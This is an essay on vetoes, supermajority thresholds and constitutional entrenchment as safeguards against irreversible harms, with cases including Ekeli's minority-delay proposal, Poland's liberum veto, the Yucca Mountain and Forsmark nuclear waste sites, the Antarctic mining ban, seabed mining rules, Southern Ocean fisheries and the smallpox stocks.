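An assembly can use a review to estimate how likely a dam is to burst, but not to settle who may impose that risk on whom. Once the dam has passed its review, a bare majority can flood the valley even if everyone who lives there objects. A veto could prevent that, and could be held by, for example, a minority of legislators, a guardian for future people, a social group or the community in most danger.

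The strength of the veto matters as much as who holds it. An absolute veto blocks a proposal outright, a delaying veto only postpones it, and an overridable veto blocks it unless another body overrules the veto.

### A third of the legislature

*Constitutional Experiments* (Ekeli 2009) proposes giving any group of at least one third of legislators two rights, either of which they could use against a bill they believe may seriously harm future generations. The first would postpone the bill's final enactment until after the next election. The second would send the bill to a referendum at least one year, and perhaps at most two years, after the demand, so that voters have time to inform themselves.

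The minority would first have to present a prima facie case, one good enough to accept unless rebutted. The burden of proof would then shift to the members who reject it. A smaller group, for instance a tenth of the legislators, could take the dispute to a constitutional or supreme court. The court could refuse the delay if it found the minority's case unconvincing or suspected a tactical motive (Ekeli, 2016, *Electoral Design, Sub-Majority Rules, and Representation for Future Generations*).

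Suppose 34 members produce a geologist's report of a fault under the dam. The other 66 can try to persuade the court that the report shows no serious danger, or wait for the election and then pass the bill with 51 votes.

Under a two-thirds threshold, the same 34 could defeat the dam by voting no, without giving any reason, and the majority would never have to answer for the result. Ekeli's rules let the majority decide but require it to do so in public, so the 51 members who vote to flood the valley have to answer for it. Vermeule considers forcing a public decision an important virtue of submajority rules. In either house of the US Congress, for example, one fifth of the members present can demand a roll-call vote, which records how each member voted. Four of the nine Supreme Court justices can put a case on the Court's agenda, though deciding it takes a majority.

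Ekeli also expects majorities to write more careful bills to avoid the delay, but admits that the effect on actual decisions is an open question.

Members might invent a concern for posterity to hold up any bill they dislike. Ekeli answers that they would have to argue their case in public, that the court could reject it and that voters could punish them. The court may be a weaker check than this suggests, because once the burden of proof has shifted, the majority has to rebut a scenario about the distant future, which is hard to do for a technology that nobody has used. Many weak demands would probably succeed, which is tolerable only because a successful demand does no more than delay the bill.

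Legislators also disagree about what future people need. In Ekeli's example, a majority wants more nuclear power to limit global warming, and a minority fears its risks. Ekeli thinks this poses no serious problem because the debate stays open, but greenhouse gases would keep accumulating during the delay. The two rights also apply only to bills, so members who think inaction endangers future people can't use them. And if 67 members out of 100 are permanently short-sighted, the other 33 are one short of the 34 they need. Ekeli concedes that this would seriously undermine the proposal.

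### Guardians for the unborn

A country could instead appoint people to represent future generations. The political scientist Tine Stein, whose plan Ekeli describes, proposed an ecological council that would review bills for environmental harm and could delay them, much as the British House of Lords can. The legislature would elect its members for a single nine-year term, so they would not face re-election. Ekeli objects that Stein doesn't say how long the council could delay a bill. A deeper problem is that giving the council more power would give the parties more reason to fill it with loyal members.

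Israel tried a milder version in 2001, when its parliament, the Knesset, created a Commissioner for Future Generations. The commissioner was mainly an adviser, who could give opinions on bills, join committee debates and demand information from government agencies. A committee of three members of parliament and three academics proposed candidates, and the Speaker chose one for a five-year term. The post no longer existed when Ekeli wrote in 2009.

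Future people can't choose or dismiss a representative, so no guardian has a mandate from them. The political theorist Andrew Dobson suggested letting environmental groups elect some legislators to represent future people. Ekeli replies that members of those groups would then have two votes each, and that they have no special knowledge of what is good for future people. The legislators in Ekeli's own scheme also lack a mandate from future people, although living voters can remove them.

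This objection is much stronger against an absolute veto than against a delaying one. If a guardian misjudges the interests of future people, a delaying veto may postpone a benefit to them by two years, but an absolute veto may prevent them from ever getting it.

### A veto for every interest

Ethnic or regional groups can speak for themselves, but a two-thirds threshold or a second vote does little to protect a group that makes up 5 percent of the population. John C. Calhoun, a former US vice president from South Carolina, proposed a drastic remedy in *A Disquisition on Government*, published in 1851 after his death. He argued that the government should act only if each major interest in society consents, and he called this a concurrent majority. He expected it to produce compromise, because no side could get anything done alone.

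Calhoun most wanted to protect the interest of Southern slaveholders. Enslaved people, who had far more at stake, would have had no veto. *When Should the Majority Rule?*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, repeats Schwartzberg's observation that rules limiting majorities have often benefited powerful groups, including slaveholders. It adds that many such rules date from the end of authoritarian or oligarchic regimes, when the outgoing elite wanted insurance against elections. Anyone considering giving a group a veto should therefore ask whether the group wants to refuse a harm to itself, like the people of the valley, or to go on harming others, like the slaveholders.

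Calhoun cited Poland as evidence that a state could function even if it needed everyone's consent. Under the liberum veto, a single deputy in the Sejm, the parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, could end a session and void everything it had passed. A deputy first broke up a session this way in 1652. In the following century the Sejm often passed no laws, and foreign powers learned that they could stop a tax or an army reform by bribing one deputy. The constitution of 1791 abolished the veto, but by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country among themselves. The veto was only one cause of Poland's collapse, but failing to agree to pay for an army did not preserve the status quo.

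### How vetoes multiply mistakes

Even honest veto holders can block too many sound projects. Suppose each holder wrongly objects to a sound project 5 percent of the time, independently of the others. The project survives only if nobody objects, so its chance of surviving is 0.95 raised to the power of the number of holders. Ten holders would block 40 percent of sound projects, and 27, the number of member states in the European Union, would block 75 percent.

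More holders also catch more unsafe projects. The last column assumes that each holder objects to an unsafe project 60 percent of the time.

| Veto holders | Sound projects stopped | Unsafe projects that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% |
| 3 | 14% | 6% |
| 5 | 23% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.01% |
| 27 | 75% | Almost none |

The best number of veto holders depends on the stakes. It is nine if sound and unsafe projects are equally common and approving an unsafe project is 99 times as bad as rejecting a sound one. But requiring two of ten holders to object works better than giving nine people a veto each. It stops 9 percent of sound projects and lets through about one unsafe project in 600, so the expected harm is about a third lower. Anyone who wants many groups to have a say could start by requiring a second objection. A foreign power would then also have to bribe two deputies instead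 of one to block a decision.

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse cases in which any one person can take a step alone, such as a scientist revealing a dangerous discovery that all the others want to keep secret. If each of N people has a probability p of mistaking a harmful step for a good one, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This "unilateralist's curse" can arise even if nobody is selfish or biased, because random errors are enough and the most optimistic person decides. They point out that a veto creates the same problem in reverse, since it lets the most pessimistic person decide.

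One of their remedies is for each person to discount their own judgment, as a juror with doubts may do when conviction has to be unanimous. Bostrom and colleagues use a simple model in which a project is as likely to be good as bad and everyone's estimate contains a random error of typical size 1. If four people can each act alone, each should act only if they estimate the benefit at more than 1, rather than whenever their estimate is above zero. By symmetry, each of four veto holders should object only if they estimate the harm at more than 1. These thresholds treat blocking a good project and allowing a bad one as equally bad, so veto holders should object more readily if the harm could be an existential loss.

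*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper by Bostrom and colleagues, defends acting without permission and notes that they concede history does not bear out their call for conformity. If acting alone has mostly turned out well, many vetoes would have blocked a lot of good. But nobody would be alive to record an existential loss, so we can't learn from history how often lone actors risk one.

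The unilateralist's curse also limits what a veto can achieve. In another example from Bostrom and colleagues, 20 countries could each cool the Earth by spraying particles into the air. If even one does, the temperature falls for everyone. A veto within one country over such a scheme, or over an AI project, doesn't stop other countries from going ahead.

### Nuclear waste in Sweden and Nevada

A nuclear waste repository has a fixed location, so the government can identify the people most exposed to it and ask for their consent. In 2009 SKB, the Swedish nuclear industry's waste company, chose a site at Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar. Östhammars kommun's *Kallelse och ärendelista kommunfullmäktige 13 oktober 2020* (2020), the agenda for the council's decisive meeting, explains that the government needed the council's approval. The government could override a refusal only if the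 repository was exceptionally important to the nation and there was no suitable alternative.

The municipal council approved Sweden's spent fuel repository by 38 votes to seven, with three abstentions, so its veto was never used (NucNet, *Municipality approves repository plans paving way for gov't go ahead*, 2020). The national government approved the repository in January 2022, a court granted the environmental permit in October 2024, and construction began in January 2025. The site should be ready for waste in the 2030s, according to SKB's *Construction begins on Swedish Spent Fuel Repository*.

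In the United States, the law gave Nevada's governor a veto over the planned repository at Yucca Mountain, but Congress could override it by a simple majority in both houses. The governor objected on 8 April 2002, according to U.S. Congress' *Public Law 107–200* (2002). The House voted to override the veto by 306 to 117 on 8 May, as PBS (2002) reported, and the Senate by 60 to 39 on 9 July, according to Physics Today's *Senate approves Yucca Mountain but Nevada continues to fight* (2002).

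The default favoured Nevada, because the governor's veto would stand unless Congress acted by late July, CBS News reported. But ILSR, a research group that favours local control, pointed out that Nevada had no reactors, while the 31 states with reactors held 62 of the 100 Senate votes. Most of those deciding whether to respect the veto therefore represented places that wanted to get rid of their waste. In practice the veto worked like a submajority rule, because it forced Congress to vote in public on a choice that would otherwise have stood without a vote.

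Nevada kept fighting in the courts and in Washington. One of its senators, Harry Reid, became majority leader in 2007, and in 2010 the Obama administration moved to withdraw the licence application. In August 2026 the site was still unfinished and abandoned (Patteson, 2026, *Why Trump is now looking beyond Yucca Mountain for storing nuclear waste*). That month Nevada's senators announced a bill to rule it out for good (Portuondo, 2026, *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal*). The White House now wants to store the waste in states willing to take it, according to *Leaked document reveals White House nuclear waste plan* (Northey and Camacho, 2026).

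Finland, where the host municipality also had a veto, is further ahead than either country. Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the expected start of disposal there. The United States still has no permanent place for its roughly 95,000 tonnes of spent fuel.

The comparison between Forsmark and Nevada is only weak evidence that consent works and compulsion fails, because Forsmark already had a nuclear power station and Nevada had none. Nevada could also keep fighting because a repository takes decades to build. If the project had taken effect at once, the Senate vote would have settled the dispute.

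### Did Östhammar sell its consent?

*Östhammars community tells the government they accept the repository for spent fuel*, by MKG, a Swedish environmental group that monitors nuclear waste, describes a municipality that depends heavily on nuclear jobs. SKB supported local sports and culture and had agreed to compensate the municipality if the government approved the repository. A council in this position may be captured, meaning that it stops looking hard for reasons to refuse and comes to serve the industry it is meant to check.

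Payment alone doesn't prove capture, since the people of the valley would have a fair claim to compensation if they agreed to move. But an absolute veto lets them demand much more than their loss. If the dam is worth €100 million to the towns and costs the valley €10 million, the valley can demand any sum in between. If ten villages each have a veto and two hold out for €50 million each, the towns would gain nothing by building the dam, so it fails, even though everybody could have been better off.

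A hold-out can demand less when another site is available. By the late 1980s the Swedes had found suitable rock everywhere, according to an account by Britain's Committee on Radioactive Waste Management that nuclear-news (2026) reposted. The committee also reports that, after angry protests, the industry learned that "you can't just turn up with a digger". If a municipality asked for too much, SKB could try another one, and if no other site was suitable, the government could use its override.

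Neither competition nor an override helps people who have no part in the bargain. Joule Post reports that the Finnish repository must isolate its waste for at least 100,000 years. Östhammar's councillors accepted a similar burden on behalf of thousands of future generations, who will not receive the compensation. A local veto protects the people who live near a hazard now, so it is a poor substitute for a standard of evidence that also protects their descendants.

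### How strong should the veto be?

The objections so far suggest different strengths for different holders.

| Veto | What it takes to go ahead after an objection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute: a Polish deputy | The deputy must give way | One mistake or bribe stops everything |
| Delaying: a third of legislators, in Ekeli's plan | An election or referendum, then a simple majority | A determined majority can still do irreversible harm |
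| Overridable by vote: Nevada | A simple majority in both houses of Congress | Those who gain from the project can outvote the objector |
| Overridable on set grounds: a Swedish municipality, for nuclear waste | Exceptional national need and no better or willing site | The government judges its own case |

A Swedish law that took effect in June 2026, Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om regeringens godkännande av kärntekniska anläggningar* (2026), uses two of these strengths. It gives municipalities a veto over new reactors that the government can't override. For nuclear waste, the government can go ahead without the municipality's consent on grounds much like the old ones. This distinction is sensible because the country can look for other sources of power if a municipality refuses a reactor, but waste that every municipality refuses stays in temporary storage.

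The same distinction applies to the dam. If the towns could protect themselves with flood walls, giving the valley an absolute veto would do them little harm. If the dam is the only protection against a flood that could kill thousands, somebody should be able to override the valley's refusal. An independent court could decide whether the need is exceptional and whether there is no alternative. The assembly's ordinary majority should not decide this, because it wants the dam.

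Existential risks are harder to fit into this scheme because everyone is exposed to them. If exposure entitled people to a veto, every country could claim one. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations wrongly objected to 1 percent of sound projects, independently of the others, together they would block 86 percent of such projects, including those that make extinction less likely. Giving the veto to a few holders with separate evidence, and requiring at least two of them to object, would block far fewer.

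A veto holder also needs protection against losing the veto. Swedish municipalities used to have a veto over uranium mines. Dalton (2026) reported in *Swedish Vote Creates Framework For Uranium Mine Development* that on 11 June 2026 the parliament voted to stop regulating these mines as nuclear facilities, so a mine no longer needs explicit municipal consent. An assembly determined to build the dam could likewise repeal the valley's veto with 51 votes and then approve the dam with the same 51, unless something stronger than ordinary law protected the veto.

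## May one majority bind later majorities in order to protect them?

Entrenching the valley's veto, or an outright ban on dams, would stop 51 members from repealing it, even if repeal were right. An assembly that entrenches a rule decides on behalf of later voters, some of them not yet born, and usually defends this by saying that it is protecting them.

### Nineteen years

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789, Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He thought not, because "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use property and take its produce without destroying it. From a French mortality table, he calculated that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead within about 19 years. He concluded that every law, constitution and public debt should lapse after that time, because most of the people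 who could have agreed to it would be dead. Enforcing it for longer, he wrote, would be "an act of force, and not of right".

Jefferson denied that the power to repeal laws leaves later voters equally free, because factions, bribery, unequal representation and procedural obstacles can prevent a majority from using it. His argument is even stronger against entrenched laws, which are designed to be hard to repeal.

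In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790), Madison answered that if laws kept lapsing, most property rights would lapse too, and people would fight over whether to restore or change them. He also argued that a constitution with an expiry date would command less respect and might leave the country without a government. He added that the living owe something for the improvements the dead leave behind. A debt that paid for repelling an invasion, for example, benefits people for generations. His test was whether the burdens one generation passes on exceed the benefits.

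Madison also thought that people tacitly assent to the laws they inherit if they don't object. This argument works poorly for an entrenched law, because if 60 of the 100 members vote to lift the ban on dams and fail, they have objected openly and the ban still binds them. But Madison added that majority rule rests on an agreement, and that a society could agree to require a larger share of the vote.

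Neither letter settles what to do about the valley. By Madison's test, a dam that prevents floods for a century could compensate the people who inherit it for the loss of the valley. Jefferson let the living manage the earth as they please, but only in usufruct, so they may fish the river but not wipe out the fish. Despite his objections to Jefferson's principle, Madison hoped that legislators would keep it in mind to limit the burdens they place on their successors, and a permanent lake may burden those successors more than a law would.

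### Ulysses and other people

Precommitment means restricting your own later choices because you expect to choose badly. In Greek myth, Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Constitutional theorists often use the story to describe a people that, in a calm moment, limits what it can do in a later panic.

The philosopher Jon Elster made the comparison famous in his 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens*, but later doubted that it fits constitutions, because their makers may be binding other people rather than themselves. An assembly elected fifty years from now will not have chosen its restrictions, as Ulysses did. Precommitment reasonably describes members who fear that they will panic after next spring's flood, but entrenchment over longer periods needs a different justification.

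### If gravel is allowed, why not a two-thirds rule?

Lawyers have long held that one legislature may not bind the next. Ohio had "permanently established" the town of Canfield as a county seat, but the US Supreme Court ruled that later legislatures could move the seat. Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, argue for abandoning this doctrine. In their example, one majority bans bicycles from a park and requires a two-thirds vote to lift the ban, while another replaces the park's smooth paths with gravel. A later majority that wants bicycles may lack the votes to undo the first decision or the money to undo the second. Everyone accepts that a legislature may lay gravel, so Posner and Vermeule see no reason to deny it the power to entrench.

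They also say that entrenchment can help a government borrow more cheaply, by making it harder for its successors to repudiate the debt, and can let politicians take a dispute off the agenda while they deal with other business.

The two-thirds rule protects the ban only if repealing the rule also takes two-thirds. Otherwise 51 members could repeal the rule first and the ban second. They could also call their dam a weir, and someone would have to decide whether the ban still applied. Ekeli points out in *How Difficult Should it be to Amend Constitutional Laws?* that where courts can strike down laws, a constitution that is hard to amend gives judges more power. Even a rule that protects itself from repeal depends on people obeying it. Posner and Vermeule's main example is the US Senate's 60-vote rule for ending debate, but in 2013 a simple majority of senators reinterpreted it so that it no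 longer applied to most nominations.

The comparison with gravel is slightly unfair to the critics of entrenchment, because 51 members can repave a path if they are willing to pay, but they can't lift the bicycle ban without more votes. The ban is still easier to undo than the dam, since no sum of money will bring back the fish. If 51 members may flood the valley for good, it is odd to say that they may not require 67 votes before anyone floods it.

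Hohnerlein, in *Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments*, is more selective, arguing that the way a constitution came about can't justify whatever it contains. Support for even a broadly agreed rule can shrink to a minority, and parties that foresee this have a reason to entrench their own programmes. Austria's grand coalitions did so repeatedly, and in Hungary a single party, Fidesz, had enough seats to do it alone. In Chile's transition to democracy in 1989, supporters of the outgoing dictatorship preserved appointed senators and the army's autonomy.

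Hohnerlein therefore judges entrenchment by the content of the entrenched rule. Guarantees of the democratic process, and rights that ensure respect for individuals, have a better claim to entrenchment than cultural traditions or economic policy. A ban on dams looks like economic policy, but it also resembles a guarantee of the democratic process if its purpose is to let later voters decide about the valley. This reasoning would justify entrenching a ban on flooding the valley, but not a subsidy for the people who fish there.

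### Why a ban can leave more choice than a dam

A later assembly can lift a ban on the dam but can't restore a flooded valley, so the ban leaves later majorities more choice. This is a reason to refuse the dam, but refusing it doesn't require entrenchment. The reason to entrench the ban is that any later assembly could build the dam and take the choice away from all those after it. Suppose each assembly independently has a 10 percent chance of containing a majority for the dam. If 51 votes are enough to lift the ban, the valley has a 35 percent chance of surviving ten assemblies. If lifting the ban takes 67 votes, and each assembly has a 1 percent chance of containing that many supporters, the valley's chance rises to 90 percent.

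On this view, entrenchment prevents any one majority, including the present one, from deciding for everyone who comes later, so the present majority need not claim to know better than its successors. This is the best argument for entrenchment, and it is strongest for existential loss, after which there would be no later majorities.

But entrenchment can become irreversible too. With a 1 percent chance of repeal in each assembly, the ban would last for 100 assemblies on average, or 400 years if each assembly sits for four years. If its supporters can always win 34 seats, the ban will last as long as the constitution does. Formal thresholds may not be the only obstacle to repeal. Hohnerlein notes that putting a rule in a constitution can make it seem morally right, which makes it harder for people to argue for change. Germany amends its constitutional rules on federal powers every few years,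 but has rarely changed those on fundamental rights.

The ban may also rest on a mistake. The assembly that adopts it knows less about the valley than later ones will, yet its opinion counts for more than theirs. Posner and Vermeule accept that this is a disadvantage, and would weigh it against the benefits of commitment case by case. Suppose biologists find the same fish in the next valley. That may convince 60 members that the ban is no longer needed, while the other 40, who oppose the dam because it would spoil the view, keep the ban in force. To prevent this, the drafters could state the ban's purpose and let 51 members lift it once an independent review finds that the purpose no longer applies.

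Finally, a ban leaves later majorities more choice only if they can still take the option it forbids. A town may grow over the only suitable site for the dam, and an asteroid may strike before a later majority can lift a ban on deflecting it. Proposed halts on AI development raise the same problem.

### What happens in Antarctica in 2048

In 1988 the states that govern Antarctica adopted a convention to regulate mining there, on the assumption that mining might be compatible with protecting the environment. Australia announced in May 1989 that it would not sign, and France soon joined it in calling for a ban. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*, negotiators then took less than a year to draft a protocol that bans mining. Article 7 prohibits any activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research (Centre for International Law, *1991 Protocol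 on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*).

The ban has no expiry date, although many people believe it expires in 2048. In 2023 the treaty states warned against this myth in a declaration issued in Helsinki, as the Daily Maverick's *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* reported. A second way of amending the Protocol becomes available in 2048, 50 years after it came into force in January 1998.

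| | Until January 2048 | Additional procedure from January 2048 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | The Consultative Parties, the states that take the decisions at treaty meetings | Any one Consultative Party can demand a review conference |
| Who must agree to the amendment | All Consultative Parties | A majority of the Protocol's parties, including three quarters of the 26 states that were Consultative Parties in 1991 |
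| Who must ratify it | All Consultative Parties | Three quarters of the Consultative Parties, including all 26 |

Under either procedure, the ban continues until a binding legal regime is in force for deciding whether any mining is acceptable and, if so, on what conditions. An amendment that only deleted Article 7 would therefore not lift the ban.

At least three quarters of the 26 original states, which means 20, have to vote for the change at the conference. All 26 then have to ratify it, so each still has a veto after 2048. States that became Consultative Parties after 1991 have a veto only under the older procedure.

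Any one of the 26 can keep the ban in force for the parties that stay by refusing to ratify an amendment to lift it, but can't stop other parties from leaving the Protocol to mine. If a conference adopts such an amendment and it has not come into force three years later, any party may give notice that it is leaving, and the Protocol stops binding it two years after that. The earliest that any state could leave by this route is 2053. Seven of the 26 can prevent this by voting against the amendment at the conference, because a party can leave this way only if an amendment has been adopted. The negotiators' draft of April 1991 had required all Consultative Parties to agree to any change, but the United States insisted on weakening this requirement.

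The argument for entrenchment fits Antarctica unusually well because the minerals will still be there in 2060, scientists can keep studying them, and waiting seems to endanger nobody. The dam is a harder case because people downstream may drown during a delay. The treaty states regularly reaffirm the mining ban, but the option to withdraw will matter most if mining ever becomes profitable enough to make a state want to leave.

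### Designs for a ban on the dam

An assembly that wants to protect the valley has at least four options.

| Design | What it takes to lift the ban | If the assembly does nothing | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute clause | A new constitution | The ban stays | Nobody can lawfully correct a mistake |
| Two-thirds threshold | 67 members | The ban stays | 34 members can keep a ban that most people reject |
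| Two votes with an election in between | 51 members before the election and 51 after it | The ban stays | A lasting majority can still flood the valley |
| Sunset date with renewal | Fewer than 51 votes to renew it | The ban lapses | Deadlock or neglect removes the protection |

An absolute clause against building a dam is hard to justify, since later evidence could show that the dam is harmless or urgently needed. Such a clause makes more sense for elections, because abolishing them would take away the means of correcting any other mistake. Even then, some constitutions leave a way out by specifying how a constituent assembly can replace them. Hohnerlein mentions those of Bolivia, Colombia and Ecuador.

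In Sweden, a simple majority can amend the constitution if it wins in two successive parliaments. Ekeli proposes a longer version of this process for constitutional amendments in general. Two successive parliaments would have to approve an amendment, at least a year apart, and voters would decide on it in a referendum a year later. One third of the legislators could then demand a second referendum two years after the first. Every vote would be by simple majority, and the whole process would take at least four years. Ekeli argues that delay can provide stability without letting a minority preserve what most people consider an injustice. He accepts, however, that supermajorities may be useful where a permanent majority threatens to oppress a permanent minority.

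In the earlier example, each assembly has a 10 percent chance of having a majority for the dam. If building it requires majorities in two successive assemblies, the valley has a 92 percent chance of surviving ten assemblies, slightly better than under the two-thirds rule. The protection would be weaker in practice, because many members keep their seats and opinions from one assembly to the next, so the votes are not independent. Two votes with an independent review in between still seem the better design for the dam, because they let a lasting majority eventually get its way. They may be too weak for existential loss, since a majority can be wrong about a risk for longer than one parliament.

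A sunset date is close to Jefferson's proposal. Posner and Vermeule call it the mirror image of entrenchment, because an entrenched law stays in force even if a majority votes to repeal it, while a law with a sunset date ends unless a majority votes to keep it. Sunset dates suit emergency powers because the danger is that those powers continue. They would protect the valley poorly, since a tied vote on renewal would end its ban, and the next assembly might flood the valley before anyone restored the ban.

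The assembly could put the sunset date on the entrenchment instead of on the ban. After 19 years, say, the ban would become an ordinary law, which 51 members could repeal but which would not lapse if they did nothing. The US Constitution did something similar when it shielded two of its clauses from amendment until 1808. One of them barred Congress from prohibiting the import of enslaved people. Although that entrenchment was temporary, it prevented later majorities from stopping an irreversible harm while it lasted.

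## Do these rules prevent harm, or only preserve the default?

We can't judge a rule that makes the default hard to change without asking what it preserves. One such clause shielded an atrocity, the American slave trade, until 1808, and one such treaty now protects an undamaged continent by banning mining in Antarctica. Three international bodies that make decisions with lasting effects differ considerably in which steps they make difficult.

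### A seabed mine that 34 of 36 states oppose

The International Seabed Authority decides who may mine the ocean floor beyond national waters. Companies mainly want nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain nickel, copper and cobalt. Nodules grow by a few millimetres in a million years, so the animals that live on them would not get their habitat back after mining.

A company needs approval for its plan of work. An expert body, the Legal and Technical Commission, reviews the plan and advises the Authority's Council of 36 states. The treaty reproduced in Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS* (1994) makes approval the default for a plan the Commission recommends. The Council can reject such a plan only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of four chambers. If the Council doesn't decide by the deadline, normally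 60 days, the plan counts as approved.

The chambers make rejection harder than the two-thirds requirement alone would. Three of them have only four seats each, and one of these represents states that have invested heavily in seabed mining. If two of those four investors support a plan and the other 34 Council members oppose it, the investors' chamber ties, so it has no majority for rejection and the plan goes ahead.

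The rule has a rationale. Developed countries had objected to the original seabed regime, and a company that spends years exploring has reason to fear that states with nothing invested will refuse a sound plan. The experts are supposed to filter out bad plans. But PINA's *Deep-sea mining talks end without a framework… again* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the commission itself pointed to significant gaps in the data needed to set reliable environmental limits.

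No commercial mine has yet gone through this procedure. The Authority is still negotiating its mining regulations, and the talks will probably continue into 2027, according to RIFS's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026). By the end of the July session, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a precautionary pause, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). The Council has to adopt the regulations by consensus, which makes them hard to pass and has, more or less by accident, helped to prevent commercial mining.

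That protection is fragile. If a state requests regulations for a company that wants to mine, the Council has two years to finish them. If it misses the deadline, it must still "consider and provisionally approve" a pending plan, and lawyers disagree about whether the Council could then refuse. Nauru made such a request in 2021, and the two years ran out in 2023. A company can also try to avoid the Authority. The United States never joined the underlying convention, and Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026) reports that the country has begun its own licensing process.

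### One objection is enough in the Southern Ocean

The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) manages fishing around Antarctica. Its founding convention aims to prevent changes to the ecosystem that could not be reversed within two or three decades. Its 27 members decide matters of substance by consensus, so any one of them can block a marine reserve. If one does, fishing continues by default under the limits already in force.

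In 2009 the commission committed to a network of reserves. Seventeen years later it has created two, around the South Orkney Islands and in the Ross Sea, according to Heath (2026), in *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*. The autumn 2026 meeting was the tenth in a row to end without a new reserve. Argentina and Chile had proposed a plan for the Antarctic Peninsula that more than 150 scientific studies support. That plan and four other proposals would together protect 26 percent of the Southern Ocean. China and Russia have done most of the blocking, though Walters (2026), in *China’s Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name*, reports that China now seems to have a reserve proposal of its own.

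Consensus doesn't even reliably preserve existing protections. In 2024 the members failed to renew a measure that spread the catch of krill, the small crustaceans that penguins and whales eat, over four areas. The next season, fleets reached the overall limit so quickly that the fishery closed early, in August 2025. That limit, 620,000 tonnes, is about 1 percent of the estimated krill in the region, so one more year of deadlock may do little harm overall. Conservationists worry more about heavy fishing close to penguin colonies.

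With a two-thirds rule, 18 members could create a reserve. But a member can opt out of a measure by giving notice within 90 days, so the states with the largest fleets might keep fishing there. A reserve created by consensus at least has their agreement. Russia and China accepted the Ross Sea reserve in 2016 after years of bargaining, and one of the concessions was that it expires after 35 years unless the members renew it. The expiry date makes some sense, because if ending a reserve also takes consensus, a state that agrees to a permanent one may never get out of it.

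### Smallpox outlasts its deadlines

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century (Asher 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*). The disease has been eradicated, and the only known stocks of live virus are in two government laboratories, one in Atlanta and one near Novosibirsk.

In 1996 the World Health Assembly, the decision-making body of the World Health Organization (WHO), chose June 1999 as the date for destroying them, as WHO's *Smallpox* recounts. The Assembly has since changed its mind about the date several times:

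- In 1999 it let the laboratories keep the virus until 2002 at the latest, for research (WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2001)).
- In 2002 it extended this without a deadline, partly because of fears of bioterrorism, as VOA reported.
- In 2011 it reaffirmed that the stocks should go but left the date to consensus. It set aside an American proposal to keep them for longer and postponed the discussion to 2014, according to Lim (2011), in *WHA defers to 2014 decision on smallpox virus stocks destruction*.
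- In 2024 it endorsed keeping the virus, with a review due in 2029 or sooner (WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*).

The Assembly could have voted on the date. But the United States and Russia hold the virus, and Third World Network describes them as the strongest opponents of destruction in the 2014 debate. A majority that voted against them could not have enforced its decision.

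Delay has brought some benefits. American regulators approved the first smallpox drug, tecovirimat, in 2018. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) reports that later in 2018 most of WHO's advisers thought research on further antiviral drugs still needed live virus, though most saw no such need for vaccines beyond those already approved. An update in WHO's *Progress reports* to the 2025 Assembly mentions rare cases of mpox resistant to tecovirimat and recommends work on more drugs. WHO inspectors found nothing at the Atlanta laboratory this spring that needed immediate correction (WHO 2026).

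None of this proves that keeping the virus was the safer choice. In 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, caught the disease and died. An escape today would reach a population that no longer gets vaccinated.

Destroying the stocks would once have been clearly irreversible, but it is less clearly so now because laboratories can build the virus from published information. Destruction would therefore hinder research less than it used to, but it would also protect people less.

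### How much of this is bias?

Some of the reasons governments give for these positions are good, but people also tend to favour whatever already exists. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser measured this tendency in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988) by giving questionnaires to nearly 500 students.

In one question, students imagine inheriting a large sum from a great-uncle and choose between shares in a moderately risky company, shares in a very risky one, treasury bills and municipal bonds. In the neutral version, the inheritance is cash. In the other versions, the uncle had already put much of the money into one of the four, and moving it would cost almost nothing. Students chose an investment more often when the uncle already held it.

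Samuelson and Zeckhauser used a hypothetical election to illustrate the size of status quo bias across their questions. If two candidates would split the vote evenly for an open seat, either one would win 59 to 41 as the incumbent. A candidate who would get only 39 percent of the vote for an open seat could narrowly win as the incumbent.

If voters treated a dam the same way, about 61 percent would have to favour it on neutral terms for it to win half the vote. If the same linear relationship held at higher levels of support, about 82 percent would have to favour it for it to win two thirds. These figures are shaky because they rest on students' hypothetical choices, and legislators who have debated a dam for months may be less biased. But anyone who sets a two-thirds threshold to allow for the risks of change should check that voters haven't already allowed for them.

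### A reform that people would like afterwards

Voters can also reject a good reform even if they are unbiased. Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik explained how in *Resistance to Reform* (1991). Suppose a reform would give 51 of 100 voters €5 each and cost the other 49 €1 each, but only 49 of the winners know they will win. The remaining 51 voters know only that two of them will win and 49 will lose. Their average result is (2 × 5 − 49 × 1)/51, a loss of about 76 cents, so all 51 vote no and the reform fails. If somebody had imposed it, the 51 winners would have wanted to keep it.

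If voters adopt a reform that turns out to hurt most of them, they find out and repeal it. But they never find out who would have gained from a reform they rejected, so over time uncorrected errors accumulate in favor of the status quo.

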